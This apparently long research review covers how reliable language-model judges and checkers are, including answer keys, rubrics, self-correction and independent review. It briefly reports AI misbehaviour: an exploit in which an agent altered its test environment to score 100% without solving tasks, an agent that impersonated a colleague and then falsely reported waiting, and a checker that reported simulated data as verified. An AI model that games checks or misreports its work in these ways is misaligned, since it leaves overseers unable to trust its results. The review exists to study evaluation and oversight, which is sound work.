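The database system gave the best answers, and its mistakes were the hardest to spot. When Opus saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong answers, or about 167 of 358. The system produced only a tenth of all the wrong answers in the study, but about 40% of the wrong answers that Opus accepted. Opus's grades put the system's accuracy at 66.4%, almost 14 points too high.

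A wrong database answer is often the real result of a slightly wrong calculation. The version of SQL in the study has no median function, so the answering model often used the average instead. The resulting number is about the right size, and the sentence reporting it sounds just like a correct answer.

When Opus could read the queries and their results, the share of these wrong answers it accepted fell to 26.0%. It noticed queries that used averages instead of medians, and filters that mixed lead-free cells with cells containing both tin and lead. Across all six systems, Opus accepted about 79 fewer wrong answers in the "passages" condition than with no material, and about 74 of those came from the database system. On the other five systems, it accepted about 7% of wrong answers in both conditions.

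A judge that could read the query still missed about 93 wrong answers. The answering model can't alter the table, but it chooses the query, and a query that runs correctly can still be the wrong one for the question. To notice this, a judge has to work out the right query, including how the table labels each material. With the answer key, the false acceptance rate fell to 0.8%, or about three answers. Han and colleagues did not test a judge that could run its own queries. Such a judge might come much closer to that rate, since it could compute the answer itself instead of looking for errors in the model's calculation.

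### Where sources did make a judge reliable

Language models can now draft the summary that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks such a summary against the patient's medical record. It splits the summary into single statements, searches the record for the facts most relevant to each one, and has a judge decide whether those facts support it. At least three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, taken from summaries for 100 patients. On summaries written by a model, the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of sentences.

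The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was much weaker than Opus 5.5, but it did well because the evidence was decisive. A statement such as "the patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" concerns one person, and a single physician's note can settle it. The search had to find that note in one patient's file rather than summarize a whole literature. The search also supplied up to 50 facts for each statement. The number of facts affected accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50.

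The 92.7% agreement was easier to reach because most statements in these summaries were true to the record. When at least one clinician thought a statement unsupported, the clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time. The 92.7% is also not directly comparable with the 84.7% agreement between pairs of clinicians, which Chung and colleagues use to suggest that the system beats the average clinician. The system was compared with a consensus, which is usually easier to match than one colleague's opinion.

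The system did worse on summaries by human doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. Even when a statement only had to be sorted into "supported" or "not", agreement was about 79%. A true statement looks unsupported when the note behind it is missing, so this kind of reference can settle a question only to the extent that the record is complete.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar benefit on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The judge wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims when it couldn't see the document and 15% when it could. Using a more capable judge did not make up for a missing document. Here too, each claim was about the document itself, so the document contained the information needed to check it.

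Results from open searches are more mixed. In trivia, where one encyclopedia page can often answer a question, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that retrieved facts helped a grader recognize correct answers missing from the reference list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader's scores for correct answers were too low by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for judges that had only the list. The grader was no better than those judges at catching wrong answers.

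In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had judges choose between two long factual answers, one with planted errors. Web search raised the accuracy of a judge with a very short prompt from 63% to 81%. A more detailed prompt without search raised the same model's accuracy to 78%, and adding search then raised it by two points. Some of the apparent benefit of search may therefore come from making the judge work through the answer carefully.

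### A rubric for each question

Many questions have several acceptable answers, so a conventional key would not work. This was a problem for *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models that listen to audio invent things. Some of its questions contain a false premise, such as asking which violin technique a clip uses when the clip contains only a piano. A model can answer well by correcting the mistake or by saying that it can't identify any violin technique.

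The judge can't hear the clip, but it reads a description of it and a rubric for that question, which describes what would count as invention and what would be acceptable. Another model drafted the rubrics. The researchers then compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, looked for rubrics that were too strict or too lenient, and revised how the rubrics were written.

Soi and colleagues added the judge's components one at a time and measured its agreement with people after each step. The rubric brought the largest gain. A clearer prompt and examples labelled by people also helped, while web search changed little. The complete judge agreed with the human labels on 90.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.797. People agreed with one another about four percentage points more often.

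This fits the solar-cell results, if a rubric counts as a kind of answer key. A rubric defines what passes in the case at hand, whereas a web page offers more text on the subject. But the test put web search at a disadvantage. The judge could search only on questions about outside knowledge, which make up half the benchmark. Many of those are about invented books or who recorded a clip, which no web page can answer. The search also came after the rubric and the examples, which may already have fixed the errors that searching could have caught.

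The test also favoured the rubrics, because the researchers revised them using the same human labels they used to measure agreement, and the people who labelled the responses could see a rubric as they worked. Some of the agreement may reflect the judge and the people following the same instructions. A test on new questions, with people who had not seen the rubrics, would show how much.

### Questions that no table can settle

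A program could grade every answer in the solar-cell study, so these were not open-ended constraints. Han and colleagues hid the answer key to imitate a situation in which none exists, then used it to calculate error rates that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Six of the 755 answers rested on suspect records, several probably from tests under indoor light, but excluding them changed kappa by at most 0.005.

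The error rates don't carry over to a question such as whether a council's briefing is fair. Opus did badly without the key mainly because it lacked information. No reader, however good their judgement, could work out a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages. Someone judging a briefing's fairness has most of the evidence in the briefing and the letters behind it, so a judge might do better on that question than Opus did on solar cells. It might also do worse, since people disagree about what fairness requires.

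The near-perfect score with the key doesn't carry over either, because the key meant that each verdict only required comparing numbers or names. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave 54 models a reference answer for each of 1,994 written answers and compared the models' scores with those of human experts, who could give half marks. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.81 with the experts, whose average kappa with one another was 0.80. Even with a good reference, somebody has to decide whether an answer that covers most of it deserves full marks, half or none.

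*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that people and GPT-4o disagreed mainly over partial support when judging whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. Another person reviewed the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge, who had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage. An error rate measured against human labels therefore includes some of the humans' own errors.

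## When the reference is wrong, ignored or too narrow

Claude Opus graded the solar-cell answers almost perfectly because a program had computed the answer key. People or other models write most keys, and some of the answers in them are wrong, out of date or only one of several good ones. A judge given a faulty key can repeat its mistakes, or ignore the key and rely on what it learned in training.

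### Judges that overrule the key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges false answer keys to see how they would respond. They took short factual questions from four public collections and replaced the true answers with false ones in two ways. In a random swap, the false answer came from another question in the same collection whose answer was of the same type, such as a person or a number. In one key, for example, the University of California had 126 campuses instead of 10. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 invented a mistake that a person might make, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept a plausible swap only if no judge accepted the false answer when asked about it directly.

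GPT-4o then wrote one sentence that gave the true answer and another that gave the false one. Pairing both sentences with both keys produces four cases. The judge should pass a sentence that matches the key and fail one that contradicts it, whatever the facts are, so a judge that follows the key will score equally well with either key.

With the true keys, every judge graded at least 92% of the random-swap cases correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost with the false keys. The averages, calculated from the study's figures, weight the four collections equally.

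| Judge | Random swap, average | Random swap, science questions | Plausible swap, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 49 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 60 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 48 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29 | 49 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27 | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 41 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26 | 58 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26 | 44 | 5 |
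| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 17 | 40 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o did no better than chance. It accepted only 14% of the sentences that matched the false key, but rejected most of the true ones, as the key required. Qwen2.5 72B deviated further from the key, accepting 77% of the true sentences.

The judges overruled the key most where they were likely to know the answer, losing much more accuracy on stable facts than on fast-changing ones. A judge lost almost no accuracy when the false key was an answer it had given earlier, so the judges could clearly compare answers with a key.

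Lee and colleagues tried to fix this with different prompts, but only for GPT-4o. Telling the model to rely on the key alone and ignore outside knowledge reduced the average loss on random swaps from 36 points to 24. Worked examples with false keys made little difference (34 points). Asking the model to reason before its verdict raised the loss to 39 points, and a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts raised it to 41. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had cited its own knowledge against the key. On plausible swaps, though, reasoning with a vote cut the loss from 14 points to 6.

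The results in Lee and colleagues' own table cast doubt on their claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of model judges. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones of the same family, but models trained to reason did much better, and GPT-5, released in 2025, hardly had the problem. Random swaps are also a poor imitation of real mistakes. A person who read that a university has 126 campuses might reasonably suspect a mix-up in the answer sheet.

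### Judges that obey it

GPT-5 shows the opposite danger. It rejected all the plausible false answers when asked about them directly, but when those answers were the key, it passed at least 99.6% of the sentences that repeated them. The task called for that. In ordinary use, however, a judge that followed a wrong key this way would mark false answers correct and true answers wrong, and nobody reading the scores would know.

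People supply an answer key because they don't trust the judge's own knowledge, so a judge that overrules the key defeats the purpose of supplying one. But if the judge always follows the key, every error in the key carries over into its verdicts.

Which is worse depends on whether the key or the judge is right more often when they disagree. Suppose a key is right on 95% of 1,000 questions, the judge's own knowledge is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The key will be right and the judge wrong on 190 questions, and the reverse will be true on 40, so the judge should follow the key. If the judge's knowledge is right on 98%, the numbers become 19 and 49. Overruling the key would then produce more correct grades, but those grades would be little more than the judge's opinion.

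A judge could grade by the key and separately report where it disagrees, so that a person can check the disputed questions. Researchers who audit answer keys already use disagreement in this way.

### How often the key is wrong

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for errors in the answer keys of cybersecurity tests. It flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked that answer wrong. An automated verifier then checked about 1,000 flagged questions against sources, and people validated a selection of the results. The key was wrong on 238 of the questions (24%) and right on 653 (65%). On the rest, either both answers were wrong or the verifier couldn't tell. Overruling the key on every flagged question would therefore have made these tests less accurate. The 24% applies only to flagged questions, and the error rate across all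 questions is presumably much lower.

*From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 medical questions: 445 on which the four leading models had disagreed, another 107 that all twelve models had missed, and a random sample of 60 that all twelve had solved. Claude answered each question before rating its key and did not see the other models' answers. It flagged 136 keys, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend them, agreed that 125 were faulty. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed their ranking.

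On 94 of the questions that none of the twelve models solved, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's. The audit judged the key faulty on 59 of these, but "faulty" included keys that were ambiguous or had an equally good alternative, and the reviewer preferred the models' answer on only 45. The audit also relied on models throughout. If they share a medical misconception with the models that took the test, the audit will count a correct key as faulty.

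Estimates for whole tests are lower. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, cites a finding that errors in the answer key limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a general-knowledge test, to about 96%. It also cites an audit of fourteen Arabic tests in which native speakers reviewed items that models had flagged and removed at most 3.1% of the items from any one test, for faults that included wrong or missing answers. An error rate of 3% or 4% hardly matters when a model scores 60%, but most of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 95% could be due to errors in the key.

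For open-ended constraints, it is less clear what counts as a wrong key. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set whose key records which of two chatbot replies is better. Its method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Confirmed errors therefore range from 0.4% to 2.2% of the test set, mainly because the models differ in how strict they are about calling a preference wrong.

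### One reference, many good answers

A correct reference can also mislead, because many tasks have more than one good answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a single example helps in such cases. They used 1,385 pairs of answers to requests such as summarizing or rewriting a text. People had already marked the better answer in each pair. Eleven open models had to pick the better answer, with and without an example answer by GPT-4o.

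The example raised the judges' average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%. The prompt mattered, because two older prompts that supplied a reference with little guidance gained only about two points each. The new prompt told the judge to check facts against the example and consider how closely each answer matched it. It also discouraged content that went beyond the example, so a judge could penalize a good answer for including something GPT-4o had left out.

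Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5 14B lost about a point. GPT-4o scored 86.8% when judging without a reference, higher than any of the eleven models scored with its help. Much of the benefit may come from giving weak judges some of a stronger model's knowledge, in which case letting the stronger model judge would be more accurate.

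Shi and colleagues also found that human-edited references raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hardest set from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the editor revised only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had previously misjudged, so the edits could hardly have lowered its score. The test therefore can't show how much human editing helps in general.

Adding more references raised accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% with one reference from a strong model to 82.2% with a vote over three and 82.3% with a vote over five. All five came from leading chatbots, which may well write similar answers. References that took different approaches might add more.

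The example also made the judges agree with one another more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. Judges can agree and still be wrong, as the models that sorted rules for Rhodes often were, but here accuracy rose too. The two figures together also show how often the judges erred on the same pairs. Since there are only two possible verdicts,

share of pairs that two judges both get wrong = (1 + agreement) / 2 − accuracy

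where both quantities are averages over the judges. The result is 14.6% without the example and 11.6% with it. When one judge erred, another erred on the same pair about 55% of the time in both conditions. The example made mistakes rarer but no more independent.

Accuracy and agreement did not always rise by similar amounts. On pairs designed to fool judges with attractive but wrong answers, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and agreement by only 2.0. On conversations with several turns, agreement rose by 7.1 points and accuracy by 5.8, but an older prompt without a reference was already almost as accurate as the new prompt with one (76.5% against 76.7%). Measuring only agreement would have suggested that the reference helped most with conversations and rewriting tasks, and hardly at all with the deceptive pairs.

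An example of a correct answer can make a judge worse at finding errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge checked summaries of news articles. When it could see the article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain, and with the reference summary alone, the judge did no better than with no material. A likely reason is that two accurate summaries of an article can select different facts, so a judge that compares them finds differences that aren't errors. In the same study, a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

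When a reference answer is too narrow, overruling it can seem reasonable. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), researchers checked 30 verdicts by a judge and found one mistake, on the vague question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?". The reference covered only one reading, about who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model took the question to be about the two characters, a more obvious reading, and said it was reading it that way. The judge broke the rules of the test by ignoring the reference and accepting the answer, but the researchers found the answer hard to fault.

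### Checks that are too strict or too lenient

Programs that check an agent's work can be too narrow in the same way. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write such programs from the task description alone, before anyone had attempted the task. They then ran the programs on work of known quality, including a reference solution, no work at all, and versions of the solution with parts cut or damaged. Their own set-up, also called Veritas, gives the coding agent a description of the evidence the program will receive, a library of rules from the field, and advice to keep each test as loose as possible while still separating good work from bad.

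On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the Veritas programs rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the faulty versions. They accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while programs from seven ordinary coding tools accepted between 30% and 42% of them. These figures count a missing verdict as an error, but Veritas gave no verdict on only 7 of 189 attempts, so it did reject most of the reference solutions it failed to accept.

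In one case, a simulated airline customer wanted to book a flight and use her full free baggage allowance. The coding tool wrote a program that required zero bags, because it treated the cheapest fare as including none. As a silver member, she was entitled to one, so the program rejected a correct booking. With access to the rule library, the same tool got the allowance right. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the advice on writing tests and kept the library, the programs included more requirements and rejected more correct work. Their agreement with the official verdicts on the customer-service tasks fell from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.25.

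False acceptance was a bigger problem with the official checking programs that come with such tests. On 57 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official check was too weak to catch every faulty attempt. In 24 of these, the right outcome left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. That comparison was the only check in 23 of the 24. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 official checks gave full marks to a solution that was missing a whole block of changes. Another official check passed a medical survival analysis even after the survival times were replaced with random numbers.

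Cutting pieces out of a correct solution can reveal only that a check is too lenient, so the DeepSWE figure can't show whether checks are more often too lenient or too strict. An audit of Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, provides better evidence because it covered both kinds of error. Of 158 faults that survived a review, 91 made the check too lenient and 29 made it too strict, although the researchers confirmed only 36 of the 158 by running an example.

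Official checks, too, may start out overly strict. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening. A year later, other researchers found that the tests for 26 of the 500 still accepted wrong solutions. People may notice excessive strictness sooner than leniency, because someone whose correct work fails has a reason to complain.

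### What to ask of a reference

A reference's usefulness depends on who made it, so that is the first thing to check. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a judge answered each question and then used its answer as the key. This helped it catch wrong answers when the key was right, but led it to penalize correct ones when the key was wrong. References from a weak model may add almost nothing. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o's references raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 2.4 points, while those of a small older model raised it by 0.2.

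The named author of an answer key may also have copied it from an older source. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious labels in seven tests, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were wrong. Some of the errors came unchanged from older datasets, so it helps to know how the original author arrived at each answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) traced wrong keys in a test of medical calculations to misread patient details and faulty scoring logic. Some questions couldn't be answered, and the paper proposes changing their keys to "not available" so that a model gets credit for declining to answer.

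A reference is also unreliable if the agent can alter it. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify, and the scoring program relied on their output, so even tests that were perfect at the start gave no protection.

A reference also has to be current, as the replaced internet standards showed. The swapped-key experiment suggests judges offer little help in catching outdated references. They objected least to false keys about fast-changing facts, which are the keys most likely to go out of date.

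Finally, the reference has to cover everything the constraint requires. Lists of each side's main arguments aren't enough to check whether the council's briefing is fair, because they don't settle how much weight each argument should get. A judge that follows the lists too closely might also object to a sound point that neither side thought of.

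## Checking one's own work, and what makes a second check independent

When no good reference exists, the easiest check is to ask the agent to review its own work, which requires no other model or new data. People catch mistakes by rereading, but the early evidence that models can do the same was weaker than it looked.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the reported gains from self-correction depended on the answer key. A model answered a question, criticized its answer and tried again, while the software compared each attempt with the key and stopped at the first correct one. The model therefore could not change a correct answer to a wrong one, and it got extra tries at the questions it had answered incorrectly.

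Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Rewording the request didn't raise accuracy either. GPT-4 Turbo's arithmetic accuracy fell by 1.5 points when the prompt asked for "any serious problems you find", and by half a point when it simply asked the model to verify the answer.

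Other gains came from review prompts that contained more information about the task than the first prompt had. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score on one writing exercise from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 82%, and self-correction lowered that to 75%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles whose solutions a program can check, so they could count how often GPT-4 misjudged a solution. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. Checking its own work cut the share of puzzles it solved from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, where a solution is a series of moves that rearranges blocks, it rejected only 15% of correct solutions, and self-checking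 raised its score from 40% to 55%.

### What an outside signal added

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares these results with what the same models achieved with outside help.

| Task and model | First attempt | After self-correction | With an outside signal | What the signal was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% | Answer key decides when to stop |
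| Common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% | Answer key decides when to stop |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% | Program checks each solution |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% | Program names the first error |
| Code repair, GPT-4 | Not given | 33.3% | 52.6% | Feedback from people |

The outside signal did better in every row, but its source differs between rows. In the first two rows it comes from the answer key. Anyone who had the key wouldn't need the model's answer, so these rows only show what perfect feedback could achieve. In the two puzzle rows, the signal is a mechanical check. Only the code-repair row compares one reader's opinion with another's, which is the usual situation with an open-ended constraint. Cai and colleagues warn that the figures don't show that every internal check fails.

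For most of the puzzles, a reliable verdict mattered more than the accompanying criticism. GPT-4 solved 44% of the graph-colouring puzzles when it tried each one 25 times without feedback and a program picked out any correct solution. Stechly and colleagues say that more detailed feedback made very little difference, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 scored 60% when the program reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error.

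These models date from 2023, and newer ones are much better at finding mistakes. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from leading models' solutions to olympiad problems, then had 29 models grade the same steps. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 86% of the faulty steps as correct, and GPT-5 at most 21%. The task matters too, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues for studying self-correction task by task instead of asking whether it works in general.

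### Agreeing with one's own mistakes

A model that reviews its own answer in the same conversation may defend it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by giving the checker a fresh context (a new conversation without the reasoning behind the answer). Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five collections. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer, and classified the answer as correct or incorrect.

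On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate. GPT-4 had erred in the opposite direction on graph colouring, so self-checking has no single bias that a developer could correct for.

To test whether the models were lenient with everybody, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, they found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A checker that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would accept about 70% of its own at the low end and 90% at the high end. Models also tend to favour their own writing when they compare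 it with other work, but here they judged each answer separately.

One possible explanation is that the checkers barely used the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one, the checkers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. The image did affect some verdicts, but it hardly helped the checkers tell right answers from wrong ones.

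Hiding the proposed answer so that it couldn't sway the checker didn't help much. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time, because it misread the image in the same way.

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, asks the same model a narrower question. It re-examines only the answers that the model has accepted, such as a statement that a scan shows fluid in the left lung.

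1. Contrast: the model answers again without seeing its first answer. If it now says the right lung, it writes a neutral question that would separate the two answers, such as "On which side is the fluid?"
2. Measure: in a fresh context, the model sees only the image and the new question, and records what it observes.
3. Bind: the model receives this observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if that is the original answer.

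The second step produces an observation that would have been different if the answer were false, which the solar-cell judges lacked. In the study's main table, MirageCheck cut the average false acceptance rate from 73% to 40%. The best competing method reached 59%, about 19 points higher than MirageCheck, although the abstract gives the gap as 14.6 points.

The same table implies that MirageCheck also raised the share of correct answers rejected from 16% to 38%. Balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, and guessing would score 50%. On the expert-level questions it was 51.8%, so MirageCheck was mostly just rejecting more answers there.

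In another experiment, the models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary self-checking, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. MirageCheck prevented that drop but produced almost no net gain, with accuracy ending at 41.3%. Larger models may read medical images better, but the study doesn't show whether they are as likely to accept their own mistakes.

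### Reading the result back, or asking another model

MirageCheck had to get its new observation from the model that had made the mistake, but spreadsheet software can supply one from outside that model. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes how Leni, a commercial business agent, does this. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a spreadsheet using a tool that writes formulas without calculating them, so it can't see the results. A separate program then recalculates the sheet and reads the values back. A small model trained for the purpose compares these values with the instructions, and Opus tries to fix whatever the small model flags.

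On 400 test tasks, Leni scored 91.25%, against 80.25% for Opus alone on the public leaderboard. Better prompts and surrounding software accounted for 9.5 of the 11 points. The read-back loop added the other 1.5 points, or six tasks.

The small checker was weak by one measure. Of 40 faulty spreadsheets it passed 32, a false acceptance rate of 80%, which is higher than the medical checkers' average. But it flagged none of the 357 correct ones. Dastidar gives a formula that shows why such a checker can still help:

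change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* − *p* × *f* × *b*

Here *p* is the share of work that is already right, *c* is the share of errors that the checker catches, and *r* is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. *f* is the share of correct work that the checker flags, and *b* is the share of those flags that lead the agent to break something. Leni's checker caught a fifth of the errors, and Opus repaired three-quarters of those. With about a tenth of the spreadsheets faulty and no false alarms, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points.

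The formula also explains why self-correction could lower a strong model's accuracy. GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of the arithmetic problems correctly. Fixing every error would have raised its score by only 4.5 points, and making one in 20 of its correct answers wrong would have lowered the score by more than that.

To separate the effect of reading the work back from that of using a different model, Dastidar had Opus check its own work. The check still used the recalculated values, but the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar concludes that the loop's value comes from the checker's independence and specialization. A difference of four tasks out of 400, in single runs, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The small model also differed from Opus in two ways, since it had not written the spreadsheet and had been trained for this comparison. As Dastidar acknowledges, testing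 a leading model from another company would have separated the two explanations, but nobody did so. The company that sells Leni also ran the evaluation.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new conversation. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude then reviewed them, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one. Song scored each review by combining the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A single review scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that chance could explain. A second review in the old conversation scored only 21.7%, so a new conversation helped mainly when compared with reviewing again in the old one.

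*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers of the same material. GPT-5.4 scored about as well as Claude did in a new conversation, but found partly different errors. GPT-5.4 and Claude both found 41% of the errors that either one found, compared with 52% for two separate Claude reviews. A GPT-5.4 review and a Claude review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

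The pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using a different one. The cheapest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The Claude records are also less reliable than the others. Song had to discard one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

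### Evidence that the agents already had

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received showed what had gone wrong, but it didn't act on either.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this case to show how a false belief can last through a long run. They then studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of the 68, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were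 "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. In total, agents had the evidence and did not act on it in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In seven others, an agent did act, but the run still failed.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore contradicting evidence. A run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered would not be in the sample. Their finding that no response ever fully removed an error is limited in the same way, because they defined the error in each run as the earliest one whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any error that was fully removed. The 72% is more informative, because it shows what share of these failures a careful reader of the record might have prevented.

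Even that figure depends on Claude's reading of the runs. A separate instance annotated each run, and no person has checked what the instances counted as evidence. Each instance also read the whole run with the failure already known, which makes a contradiction easier to recognize than it was for the agents at the time.

For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues could compare Claude's account with human labels that marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the origin of the error at the same step in 40 runs (45%) and within one step in 52 (59%). It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Choosing an earlier step isn't necessarily a disagreement, because Claude was looking for the first step that went wrong, while the human labelers were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run. The human labels don't cover contradicting evidence, so the comparison supports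 neither the 72% nor the 88%.

Some of the failures weren't entirely the agents' doing. In 16 of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had given. A scan of the full collection traced nearly all such answers to a content filter that had stopped the agent in charge.

Claude also listed the controls that could have caught each error. It listed an independent judge that reads the unused evidence for 70 of the 95 runs, more than any other control, but rated it the most direct control in only 11. Nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge. If it worked, it would often need no new source, because the agents already had the evidence. It would only have to check the record for contradictions, without also trying to finish the task.

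Someone still has to decide how much of the record a fresh reviewer sees. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) reports a test on 47 software designs, each with three decisions deliberately left out. Reviewers that also received the conversation behind the design found about one more missing decision per document than those that saw only the document. Without the conversation, reviewers did about as well at finding faults visible in the document. A reviewer who sees only the document can judge whether it makes sense to a newcomer, but is unlikely to notice that it omits something the team had agreed.

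Noticing an error was often not enough to correct it. In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong. The agents usually retried or made a new plan, and the new plan typically kept the belief that had caused the error.

### Four kinds of independence

People call a check independent for at least four reasons, any of which can hold without the other three. The checker may be a different model, such as another company's model reviewing the town council's briefing. It may work in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the work, as it would if the council started a new session without the agent's notes. It may have access to different evidence, such as a table from the speed-limit trial that the agent never opened. Or it may have the power to block the result, in which case the council could hold the briefing back until the reviewer passes it.

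*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested a program that could block an agent. Two versions of the agent, both using the same small model, planned how to take on a new supplier and reviewed the plan against the same checklist. Both then reported six tasks as complete, although one report lacked the required evidence. The ordinary version accepted its own reports and closed the case. In the other version, the program compared each report with its evidence and kept the unsupported task open.

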